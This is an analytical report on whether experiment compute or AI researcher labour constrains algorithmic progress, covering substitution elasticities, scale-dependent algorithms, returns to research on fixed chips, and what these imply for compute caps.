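Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that compute for experiments, not the number of researchers, constrains AI laboratories. It quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models who thought the programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". With equal weights on compute and research effort, ten times the compute could speed up research at most 3.2 times for any σ up to 1, so the remark implies a higher weight on compute. At ρ = −0.2, that weight would have to be about 0.75, and adding research effort without more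 compute could then raise the pace to only about four times today's. This is one person's guess, and some of the fivefold gain would presumably come from training bigger models, which isn't software progress. Still, like the spending data, it suggests that compute's weight is above one-half.

In a blog post that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI had no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it pointed to Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. At that value, Epoch argued, a software-driven acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson couldn't find the exact calculation behind this claim, but he reconstructs it by rounding ρ to −0.4, which gives a ceiling of about six times today's pace. He reports that economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which give ceilings of about 2 to 100 times today's pace.

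Other forecasters rely on the same kind of evidence. Tadepalli took his σ of 0.61 from Epoch's model of AI automation, and he notes that similar growth models use values of 0.5 to 0.67, based on substitution between capital and labour in whole economies. His σ describes substitution between research tasks, so it doesn't estimate how easily research effort can replace experiments. Putting 0.61 into the formula above would give a ceiling of about three, but that ceiling would not be based on data about AI research.

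The analogy to factory work is somewhat useful, because labour and equipment often complement each other. But AI researchers routinely train small models to estimate how larger ones would perform, and factory workers usually can't test a product this way.

### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

Davidson replies that researchers could learn from smaller trials, and that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. The number of experiments would then grow during a software feedback loop even if the number of chips stayed the same.

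A sceptic can answer that progress depends on the number of experiments close to the frontier in size. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for trial runs and frontier runs by the same proportion, so efficiency gains alone do not remove this bottleneck, as Chan and colleagues also point out. Davidson responds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI compute, so near-frontier experiments must have become rarer over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

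If he is right about the history, this is strong evidence against a σ near zero, because with such a σ, fewer experiments would have meant slower progress whatever the researchers did. But the history is in dispute. A commenter on a forum copy of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* pointed out that a company that once spent $1 million on a model and now spends $100 million could still be running 500 trials at a thousandth of the model's size. The experiments would have become rarer relative to the world's chips but not within that company. Davidson answered that companies had probably expanded their largest runs faster than their total compute, but added that he was not confident. By Epoch's figures, OpenAI had room in 2024 for about 900 runs at 1% of the combined size of that year's final runs. Without a comparable figure for 2015, they don't show whether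 the number has fallen. Steady progress could also have come from larger training runs, if some algorithms help only at large scale.

Smaller experiments would help, but how much depends on whether they shrink once or keep shrinking. In Whitfill and Wu's model, learning to get the same information from trials a tenth of the size multiplies x by ten, which raises the ceiling tenfold, for example from 6 to 60. That is a very large gain, but extra researchers would still add less and less as progress approached the new ceiling. To remove the ceiling, researchers would have to keep extrapolating from ever smaller fractions of a frontier run. Scaling laws let them extrapolate a model's error over a wide range of sizes, but don't show that this range can widen forever, or that it is as wide for skills that appear only in large models.

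Choosing experiments better can speed up progress only so much. Suppose one trial in twenty now leads to an improvement that the developer adopts. A researcher who could predict every result would run only the successful trials, and the same chips would yield twenty times as many improvements. To go beyond that, she would need better ideas to test. Better ideas may well come. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Historical estimates of σ miss this effect because they count workers without regard to ability. However, the survey is tiny, and its respondents were guessing about a situation that none of them had seen.

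Davidson also argues that a company needs only one way to improve AI without much experiment compute, such as software that helps existing models use tools, or models that generate their own training data. This weakens the case for a hard ceiling. In the CES formula, the scarcest input limits the pace of progress, but a developer can switch to whichever method needs that input least. Some of these methods also need chips. The Olmo 3 figures showed that generating training data can use as much energy as all the final runs combined.

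His most extreme example doesn't support his case, because AI researchers run on chips. He says infinitely many of them could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, so labour could in principle replace compute completely. But simulating a training run this way would take far more compute than running it directly.

### Stretching the formula over many orders of magnitude

Economists typically estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two. In AI research, labour might grow a thousandfold or a millionfold. Davidson calls extrapolation on that scale "truly heroic", and nobody has tested the CES formula over such a range. He adds that long-run estimates of σ tend to be higher than short-run ones, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. Reorganising takes factories years but might take fast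 AI researchers only days or weeks.

This objection weakens every number from the formula, including Epoch's ceiling of six and Davidson's preferred range for ρ of −0.2 to 0. Davidson chose that range mainly because lower values imply maximum speeds that seem too slow to him. After thinking through what abundant researchers could do and talking to people in the field, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. This is a reasonable way to form a guess, but the range can't count as independent evidence for a high ceiling, because it is based mainly on his guess about the ceiling.

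Differences within his range also matter sooner than he suggests. He writes that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar predictions until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But when labour has grown a thousandfold, the pace is already 10 times today's at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times at ρ = 0. A year's progress would then take about five weeks in the first case and eleven days in the second, which are very different problems for a government trying to prepare.

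A commenter on the forum version raised a better objection. The compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that started the deep-learning boom, while research labour has grown by perhaps three or four. If the two inputs were strong complements and are roughly in balance now, a shortage of compute must have severely limited progress in 2012. At ρ = −0.4, and assuming labour has grown by three orders of magnitude, the formula implies that doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by less than 1%, which is hard to believe. Strong complementarity also implies that companies should have spent a falling share of their budgets on compute as it became cheaper, which the commenter judged clearly false.

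Davidson accepted the objection for raw compute and moved further towards values of ρ above −0.2. He thought the near-frontier version survived it better, because the number of near-frontier experiments has not grown by many orders of magnitude, so the two inputs have stayed closer to balance. He considered another of the commenter's examples the strongest argument against that version. In it, an imaginary company has OpenAI's chips, but its staff think ten times more slowly and its best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median employee. If that company would make much slower progress, it would be a strange coincidence if better researchers stopped helping at exactly OpenAI's level. Defenders of a low ceiling can reply that researchers at real companies complain about a shortage of compute, and those at the imaginary company probably wouldn't.

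Davidson estimated a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year, despite compute bottlenecks. A range this wide is reasonable given the evidence.

### A form without a fixed ceiling

The CES formula describes research at one moment. It leaves out the effect of past discoveries on later research, which growth economists usually model in a form they owe to Charles Jones. A version with compute is

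pace = θ · A^(−β) · [(A^a · K)^γ · (A^b · L)^(1−γ)]^λ.

A is the current efficiency of software, and the pace is its growth rate. The constant θ fixes the units, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The exponents a and b measure how much software improvements increase the number of useful experiments the chips can run and the amount of work the researchers can do, respectively.

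The part in square brackets is Cobb–Douglas, so more labour always brings faster progress. With equal weights and λ = 1, a hundredfold increase in labour makes progress ten times as fast, and a 10,000-fold increase makes it a hundred times as fast. But a 10% cut in compute (K) still slows progress by about 5%, however many researchers the developer has. An analyst who thinks adding labour can speed up progress without any ceiling can therefore still expect a compute limit to slow it.

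The two approaches can also be combined by putting the CES formula inside the square brackets. Research effort at any moment then has a ceiling of γ^(1/ρ) · A^a · K, which rises as software improves. With a = 1, each doubling of software efficiency doubles the ceiling. Whether this accelerates progress depends on the returns to research effort, because each gain also makes the next one harder to find.

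Much of the dispute over near-frontier experiments is about the value of a. If trials must grow with the frontier, their growth cancels out the efficiency gains and a is zero. If a developer is willing to work for a while on models of a fixed capability, each gain reduces the compute its trials need and a is close to 1. For example, it could spend six months reducing the compute needed to run its current model, and only then use the larger AI workforce to build a more capable one.

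A rising ceiling makes progress less likely to stall by itself. Limiting chips would still lower the ceiling, because it is proportional to experiment compute, K. Halving K halves the ceiling at every level of software efficiency.

### Choosing between the specifications

Whitfill and Wu offer one statistical test, which adds training compute to the regression. If raw compute were the right input, σ should not change, but it dropped from 2.58 to about zero. This counts against the raw-compute version, but less than the size of the drop suggests, because they calculated research compute as a fixed fraction of training compute. Adding training compute therefore puts nearly the same variable on both sides of the equation, so a large change in σ would be unsurprising even if the near-frontier version were wrong.

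The most useful new data would be records of experiments that show, for each change a developer adopted, how much compute the deciding trial used, how large the final run was, and whether the gain from the trial held up in the final run. If the deciding trials have stayed at about 1% of the final run for years, the near-frontier version is right, but if they have stayed the same size while final runs grew a hundredfold, raw compute is the better measure. Data on annual spending on experiments and salaries would also help, since the two versions give different results only if spending on one has grown faster than spending on the other.

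Short of randomised trials inside a company, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The survey would be cheap, but answers about doubling would reveal little about σ. With equal weights and λ = 1, twice the researchers would speed up progress by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if σ is 1 and by 47% if σ is 2.58, and no manager can guess accurately enough to distinguish these. With ten times the researchers, the differences are larger (1.8, 3.2 and 4.6 times the pace), but few managers have seen a tenfold change in staff with the same chips. The survey would measure the weight on compute better, and that weight matters almost as much as σ for the ceiling.

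For now, a range of 0.7 to 1 for σ seems the most defensible. It covers the estimate from manufacturing, the upper end of the near-frontier interval, the raw-compute estimate with different prices, and Davidson's preferred values of 0.83 to 1. None of these sources is strong, but they share few assumptions. Within this range, experiment compute keeps at least its present influence as researchers become abundant. The baseline estimate of 2.58 is still useful as a stress test, because a policy that relies on limiting experiments would fail if that estimate were correct.

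A wrong choice would show up first in how developers divide their chips. As AI researchers become cheaper to run, a developer that can't easily replace experiments will spend a shrinking share of its research budget on labour, counting both salaries and agents, and put the savings into experiments. If labour replaces experiments easily, labour's share will grow. The hundredfold rise in OpenAI's share of compute for coding agents is weak evidence of easy replacement, because the agents started from almost nothing and were becoming able to do new work, which would raise spending on them at any σ. Labour's share will be more informative once agents do most of the research and the main change is in their price.

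The pace of progress would give a later and noisier signal. If a government caps experiment compute in the mistaken belief that labour can't replace it, developers will recover their old pace on the same chips within months, while running fewer trials for each improvement they adopt. If a government leaves experiments alone because it wrongly expects labour to replace them, developers will add agents but see little extra progress. The queue for trial runs will lengthen, and developers will start moving chips from agents back to experiments.

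## Judge whether better algorithms need larger training runs

A shortage of chips can hold back the discovery of better algorithms and also reduce the benefit of those already discovered. Suppose small trials lead an AI researcher to a new model design that saves half the training compute in a small model but 99% in a run of frontier size. A developer that can't carry out the large run gets little of the benefit. Whitfill and Wu's count of near-frontier experiments concerned the size of the trials, which is separate from the size of the final run. If most good ideas resemble this one, software gains on fixed chips would shrink even for a developer that could run all the experiments it needed.

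### Gains that grow with the training run

The main evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). They wanted to explain a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They measure a new method's compute-equivalent gain, which is 10 if an old method needs ten times as much compute to reach the same error.

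They began with a small transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its parts one at a time with older versions. They tested activation functions, encodings of word order, normalisation, learning-rate schedules and optimisers, and most of the newer versions gained less than a factor of two. Together, all the tested changes gained 7.9×, including the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an earlier network that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7×, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding other studies' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, brought the total to about 76× and left a factor of 290 unexplained.

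Gundlach and colleagues then trained each type of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. They included a "retro" transformer with four parts returned to early versions. To each they fitted the curve

L − 1.9 = k · C^(−α),

where L is the model's error, 1.9 is their estimate of the lowest error any model could reach on this text, C is training compute and k is a constant. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. On these curves, halving the error above the floor takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a modern transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with the run. It was 7.9× at about 10¹⁵ operations and 29× at about 3 × 10¹⁶, and the curves put it at 77× for the training runs of 2017, the year the transformer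 appeared. The retro transformer's slope was almost the same as the modern one's, so the later changes save about the same proportion of compute at any size.

The other gain that grew with scale came from correcting a mistake in how developers split compute between model size and training data. An influential 2020 scaling law implied that most of any extra compute should go into bigger models. In 2022 the "Chinchilla" study found that model size and training data should grow together. By the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, the correction barely improves efficiency at 10²⁰ operations, but improves it 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² and about 46× at 10²⁵.

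For a typical notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3 × 10²² operations, they extrapolate a total gain of 3,360× over an LSTM. The switch to early transformers contributes 352×, the Chinchilla correction 3.7× and everything else 2.6×. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the first two account for 88% of the total. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be only 20×. Over eleven years, these totals average 2.1× a year at the larger scale and 1.3× a year at the smaller one. At the smaller scale, cheaper hardware would have helped more than better algorithms did. Cunningham and colleagues quote higher annual rates from the same work, 2.5× and 1.5×.

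The slopes are much better established than the totals. Ho points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so the frontier figures extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured values at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Few researchers have tried to scale LSTMs well, and better tuning might narrow the gap. The result is good evidence that an advance can depend on scale, but it rests on only two changes, so it is weaker evidence that the next advance will.

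### When software gains stall

Analysts usually assume that capability depends on software quality, A, multiplied by training compute, T. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only if the training run is large enough to use them:

C = min(A, T) × T.

C is an index of capability, and min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller.

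| Software quality, A | Training compute, T | Capability if C = A × T | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 | 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 40,000 |

With training compute T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold under both formulas. Under the second formula, capability then stays at T², or 10,000, however much better the algorithms become.

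Past that point, compute is a stronger lever than in the usual formula, because halving it cuts capability by three-quarters. The danger is that unused algorithms accumulate while a government limits compute. If the government then lifted its limit and training compute doubled, capability would quadruple as soon as the developer finished a new run, even without further research.

No real algorithm has such a sharp cut-off. In Gundlach and colleagues' fits, a tenfold larger run multiplies the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4, and the transformer is still well worth using in small runs. Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason the stall might never happen. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have large runs. A developer stuck with fixed chips would look for algorithms that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already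 do to some extent, though nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

### Cheap to find, expensive to use

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest article for Epoch AI, divides algorithmic advances into two kinds. Compute-independent advances help small models and keep helping as models grow, while compute-dependent advances do little, or even hurt performance, until the training run is large. The article summarises *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), which Josephson co-wrote.

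His team tested several advances on a model with 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent advances together produced a gain of about 3.5×. For the transformer, which he classes as compute-dependent, he uses an estimate from earlier research of a 10–50× gain at large scale. He concludes that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. That seems too high, since even a 50× gain combined with a 3.5× gain makes up only 76% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

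Commenters on a forum copy of Josephson's article raised more serious objections. The only compute-dependent advance in the experiments was multi-query attention, which saves memory when a model runs, and the team measured its effect on training error, which it isn't meant to reduce. One commenter added that researchers had first demonstrated the transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention in runs of around 10¹⁹ operations, about seven orders of magnitude smaller than a current frontier run.

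This fits the data from Gundlach and colleagues, in which the transformer needed only about an eighth of the LSTM's compute even in tiny models. A researcher with very few chips would almost certainly have noticed this advantage. Only an extremely tight limit on experiments could therefore have prevented the discovery, but a limit on the size of training runs would have removed most of its value.

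Other ideas may be harder to spot. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some algorithms might reduce performance in small runs but improve it in large ones, and a developer confined to small runs would probably discard them. Scaling laws partly address this problem. As another commenter noted, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from runs a thousandth of its size. But the 2020 scaling law was also extrapolated from small runs, and later researchers traced its error partly to the size of the models and partly to the method of counting parameters. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5, describing many changes that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

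Better extrapolation would make compute-dependent advances cheaper to find, but it wouldn't let anyone benefit from them without a large run.

### Gains from data and post-training

Ho accepts that scale explains part of the measured progress, but he thinks better training data explains a lot of it too. Beren Millidge had already argued this in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (2025). One way to improve training data is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. A developer under a compute limit could distill any large model it already had, though distillation alone wouldn't make the small model more capable than the large one.

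Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the contribution of data directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text. They trained combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ operations and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data gave a 12× gain and newer models a 3.7× gain. Together they gave 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years, much less than the 44× that multiplying the separate gains would give.

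Six years of progress in runs this small is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the scale argument. However, Patel and Han expect better data to matter less in big models, because these have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a study in which filtering the data helped small runs but became counterproductive with enough compute. Gains of that kind would mostly help developers that a compute limit had confined to small runs. Patel and Han also argue that better model designs helped mainly by preventing numerical failures and memory shortages, which made very large runs possible. Their small trials couldn't show this benefit.

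Post-training is harder to classify. According to Ho, early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics benchmarks about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute. They also cost much more to run, so part of the demand for chips moved from training to inference. Forethought expects reinforcement learning to depend on scale, because a model must solve a problem at least occasionally before training can reinforce the solution, but it found no conclusive measurements. Ho noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is a more likely explanation than scale-dependent algorithms.

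*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares released models and attributes progress at the frontier mainly to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute, with shared algorithmic progress adding 7.5×. Below the frontier, the compute required for modest levels of capability fell by as much as 8,000×. The frontier result agrees with Gundlach and colleagues, but the result below the frontier seems to contradict their finding of slow progress at small scale. This may be partly because Gundlach and colleagues trained every model from scratch on the same text, while developers of small commercial models can use better data and have their models learn from larger ones. If so, a cap on training runs would slow progress at the frontier more than the spread of existing abilities.

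### Why history overstates progress on fixed chips

Researchers usually estimate software progress as whatever improvement is left after accounting for compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models is growing about fivefold a year. If larger runs also make existing algorithms more effective, researchers using this method count that effect as new software progress.

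Gundlach and colleagues show how large the error can be. They calculate the efficiency of one unchanged design, a modern transformer with mixture-of-experts, as training compute grows in line with historical trends. Its efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer, over which it has a constant 2× advantage.

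A rough correction divides measured software progress by the contribution from growth in compute. If measured progress is 3× a year, the central estimate in Ho's 2024 study, and growth in compute contributes 1.63× of that, a developer whose training runs stopped growing would progress by about 1.8× a year (3 ÷ 1.63). After three years, its software would be about 6 times as efficient, compared with 27 times at the uncorrected rate. Forethought got a similar answer from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. It found that efficiency doubled every 7 months with growing compute and every 13 months with runs held at 10¹⁸ operations.

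Even 13 months is probably too optimistic for a developer whose chip supply stops growing today. Nearly all the progress behind that figure came from the switch to the transformer, which developers can't repeat. To keep up the pace, they would need new advances of similar size that work on the chips they already have.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes a different bias, which can arise because companies decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. The standard method overstates progress if companies with better algorithms use less data, and understates it if they use more. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year appeared as 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second. He also compared the 2024 study with controlled experiments. His first-pass estimate was that the study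 had overstated the growth rate about ninefold, which would reduce 3× a year to roughly 1.13×, but he warns that the study and the experiments could differ for many other reasons.

These errors carry over into estimates of r, the returns to research effort, because the estimates count gains from larger runs as gains from research. Ho thinks correcting for this makes a software-driven acceleration less likely, but he also thinks software now improves by about 10× a year including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. That would raise r, so the net effect is unclear.

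### Telling which kind of advance dominates now

Public data can't yet show whether better algorithms need larger training runs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compared models across many benchmarks, but included too few models at different scales to test whether progress depended on scale.

A developer could test whether better algorithms need larger training runs by training last year's recipe and this year's at 10¹⁹, 10²¹ and 10²³ operations. If the new recipe saves the same proportion of compute at each size, its advances are compute-independent. If the proportion grows with size, they depend on scale. The older recipe has to be recent, because an old baseline makes gains from scaling look like gains from new algorithms. The largest of these runs would use a thousandth of the compute of a 10²⁶-operation frontier run, so a regulator could reasonably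 ask for the results every year.

Outsiders can track how much models improve when training compute stays the same. Ho compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a later OpenAI model that used about as much training compute and does far better on a test of general knowledge. He estimates a gain of 2–5× a year from such comparisons. If models trained with constant compute keep improving as fast as the frontier, and distillation from larger models doesn't explain it, compute-independent advances probably contribute more than compute-dependent ones.

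A pause in the growth of training runs, whether from a chip shortage or a legal cap, would give the best evidence on whether better algorithms need larger runs. If they do, algorithmic progress would slow once developers had applied the ideas that already worked at that size. Otherwise, progress would continue at nearly its old pace, and regulators would need to tighten a legal cap for it to have much effect.

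## Test whether a software feedback loop can sustain itself on fixed chips

A developer that has automated all of its research and can't get more chips can still enlarge its workforce by improving its software, so that the same chips run more copies of its AI researchers, or more capable ones. Those copies then improve the software again, but the remaining improvements become harder to find. Progress speeds up if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty does, and fades otherwise.

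### The growth equation

Charles Jones's growth equation describes this race. Without compute, it is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ.

A is the level of software, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and E is research effort. As before, λ is the parallelisation exponent and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

g = A^(−β) · E^λ.

If β is 1 and research effort doesn't change, software that is twice as good improves at half the rate. A company with human researchers can make up for this by hiring. To keep growth steady, λ times the growth rate of effort has to equal β times the growth rate of software, so

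r = λ/β = (growth rate of software) ÷ (growth rate of research effort).

Researchers use this ratio to estimate r from historical data. If software in some field doubled every year while research effort doubled every two years, r would be 2.

Under full automation, research effort depends on the software itself. Chan and colleagues set E = kA, where k is a constant, which turns the growth rate into

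g = k^λ · A^(λ−β).

Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). This factor is above 1 only if λ is larger than β, which means r is above 1. If r is exactly 1, software keeps growing at the same percentage rate, and if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

Setting research effort proportional to software efficiency (E = kA) is reasonable if A measures how efficiently a model runs, since doubling that efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many copies. If A measures training efficiency, the developer gets a more capable model instead of more copies. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that research effort rises in proportion to capability, which they call potentially questionable.

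The number of chips affects k, because half the chips run half the copies. A developer that loses half its chips improves its software more slowly at every software level, but its r stays the same. In this equation, a one-off cut in chips delays an accelerating loop but doesn't stop it from accelerating.

### Diminishing returns in a toy model

Eth and Davidson explain the threshold with an imaginary developer whose AI researchers each write one paper a month. The developer starts with one researcher. Two papers contain enough ideas to double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers.

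Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the one before: 2, then 6, then 18. The workforce only doubles each time, so the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the sequence is 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, and the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second case the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. The pace stays constant if the number of papers needed doubles each time. Tripling corresponds to an r of about 0.63, and a 1.5-fold increase to about 1.7.

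A feedback loop that fades can still produce fast progress at first. In another of their examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, yet software improves about 30-fold in ten months. At today's pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, it would improve less than fivefold in that time. A government that learned r was below 1 would know that progress on fixed chips would eventually slow, but it might still face a first year of very fast progress.

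### Estimates that leave compute out

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of r, mostly from Epoch AI, that compare gains in software with growth in the number of researchers.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
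| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The image-recognition estimate has the best data, but its 90% range still runs from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate in the last row is much rougher. It divides a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in US programming jobs and computer science degrees.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill extended this method to language models. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. According to Chan and colleagues, the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

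Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that these data are weak. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in transformers, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. If the wider research community grew more slowly than the group they counted, so did true research effort, and r should be higher. For output, they had only an average growth rate for each field, so they had to assume that software improved at a constant pace.

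It is also unclear what to count as output. Most of these estimates measure the compute needed to train a model to a fixed standard, which omits gains from post-training and from abilities that older models lacked. Eth and Davidson think correcting for each omission could raise r by up to a factor of two, and their best guess is 1 to 4. Output could instead be measured as intelligence, though nobody has a good way to convert a smarter researcher into a number of ordinary ones. Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than training efficiency, so this measure could give a lower r.

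### A tenfold pace in 17 months

To show what such values would mean, Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's results for the three fields, which gave λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and therefore an r of about 1.39. With λ − β at 0.39, each doubling of software multiplies the pace by 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. The first takes 4.5 months, as it does today. Reaching ten times today's pace requires log₂(10) ÷ 0.39, or about 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine, the total time is

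4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

As Chan and colleagues say, the calculation ignores any limits from compute or data, so it describes a developer that never has to wait for an experiment.

Even as an account of research labour alone, the calculation is fragile. If doubling times kept shrinking at the same rate, software would become infinitely good after 19 months, so the equation must fail at some point, perhaps well before month 17. The timing also depends on λ, and a λ of 1.40 is implausibly high. With λ at 0.5 and the same r, reaching a tenfold pace would take 24 doublings and about 44 months, by which time software would have improved 17-million-fold. The 4.5-month starting point, by contrast, makes the estimate too slow, because a developer that had just automated all its research would presumably begin at a faster pace than today's.

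### Putting compute back

Compute for experiments grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress in these data belongs to the chips. Ho and Whitfill correct for this with a Cobb–Douglas function. If only labour grows, r shrinks in proportion to labour's weight:

r on fixed chips = (1 − compute's weight) × λ/β.

Ho and Whitfill estimate compute's weight from its share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute's share was 59%. Counting only research staff, but adding their equity and a broader set of research costs, raises the share to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill use the average, 67%, which leaves labour with a third of the weight and divides r by three. The central estimates of 1.2 and 1.9 become 0.4 and 0.63. Only the top of the interval for language models, at 1.07, is still above 1.

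Ho and Whitfill also estimated r directly from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. In natural-log units, compute grew by 1.3 a year and staff by 0.85, while software efficiency across the field grew by 1.1. That gives

λ/β = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96,

which is just under 1 before the threefold cut and about 0.32 after it.

In the 17-month example, the same cut lowers λ from 1.40 to 0.47. If β stays at 1.01, the first three software doublings take 4.5, 6.6 and 9.6 months, or about 21 months in total. Without the cut, software doubles nine times in 17 months.

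The compute share could be higher than Ho and Whitfill assume. Epoch AI separately estimated OpenAI's 2024 research compute at $5 billion, not $1 billion. With $700 million in salaries, compute's share would be 88%, which would cut r eightfold. Counting equity pay would lower that share.

A bigger uncertainty is whether better software lets the same chips run more useful experiments. The threefold cut assumes that the number stays fixed. In Jones's equation with compute, the exponent *a* measures how much the number rises with software efficiency, from 0 (experiments have to grow with the frontier) to 1 (each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of useful experiments). With two-thirds of the weight on compute, r on fixed chips is λ/β × (⅔a + ⅓).

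| Starting estimate of λ/β | r if a = 0 | r if a = 0.5 | r if a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 (OpenAI's growth) | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 1.2 (papers, lowest field) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 (papers, highest field) | 0.63 | 1.27 | 1.9 |

The first column of results uses Ho and Whitfill's adjustment, and the last has no compute penalty. Eth and Davidson's adjustment is between the two, lowering their range from 1–4 to 0.5–2 for fixed hardware.

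All of this assumes that labour and experiments can replace each other fairly well. If they are complements, the ceilings that Forethought calculated apply whatever the value of r, unless better software also reduces the compute that experiments need.

A value of r somewhat below 1 seems the best guess for a developer limited to its current chips. The middle column fits the mixed evidence on whether experiments must grow with the frontier, and two of its three values are below 1. Algorithms that work best in large training runs would make the true value even lower. The case for a value above 1 depends mostly on gains that the historical estimates don't measure.

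### What simulations add

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden make that case in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start from the image-recognition estimate and adjust it five times.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Image-recognition estimate | 1.4 |
| Count more capable models as well as cheaper ones | 2.8 |
| Add post-training improvements | 4 |
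| Remove growth in experiment compute | 3 |
| Hold the scale of hardware fixed | 1.7 |
| Allow for easy ideas used up by 2030 | 1.2 |

Their first adjustment for compute cuts r by only a quarter, while Ho and Whitfill's cuts it by two-thirds. Theirs is smaller because it relies on Davidson's argument that the number of near-frontier experiments never grew, so past progress can't have depended on running more of them. That argument also creates a problem for their conclusion, because if near-frontier experiments matter most, extra labour may be a poor substitute for them.

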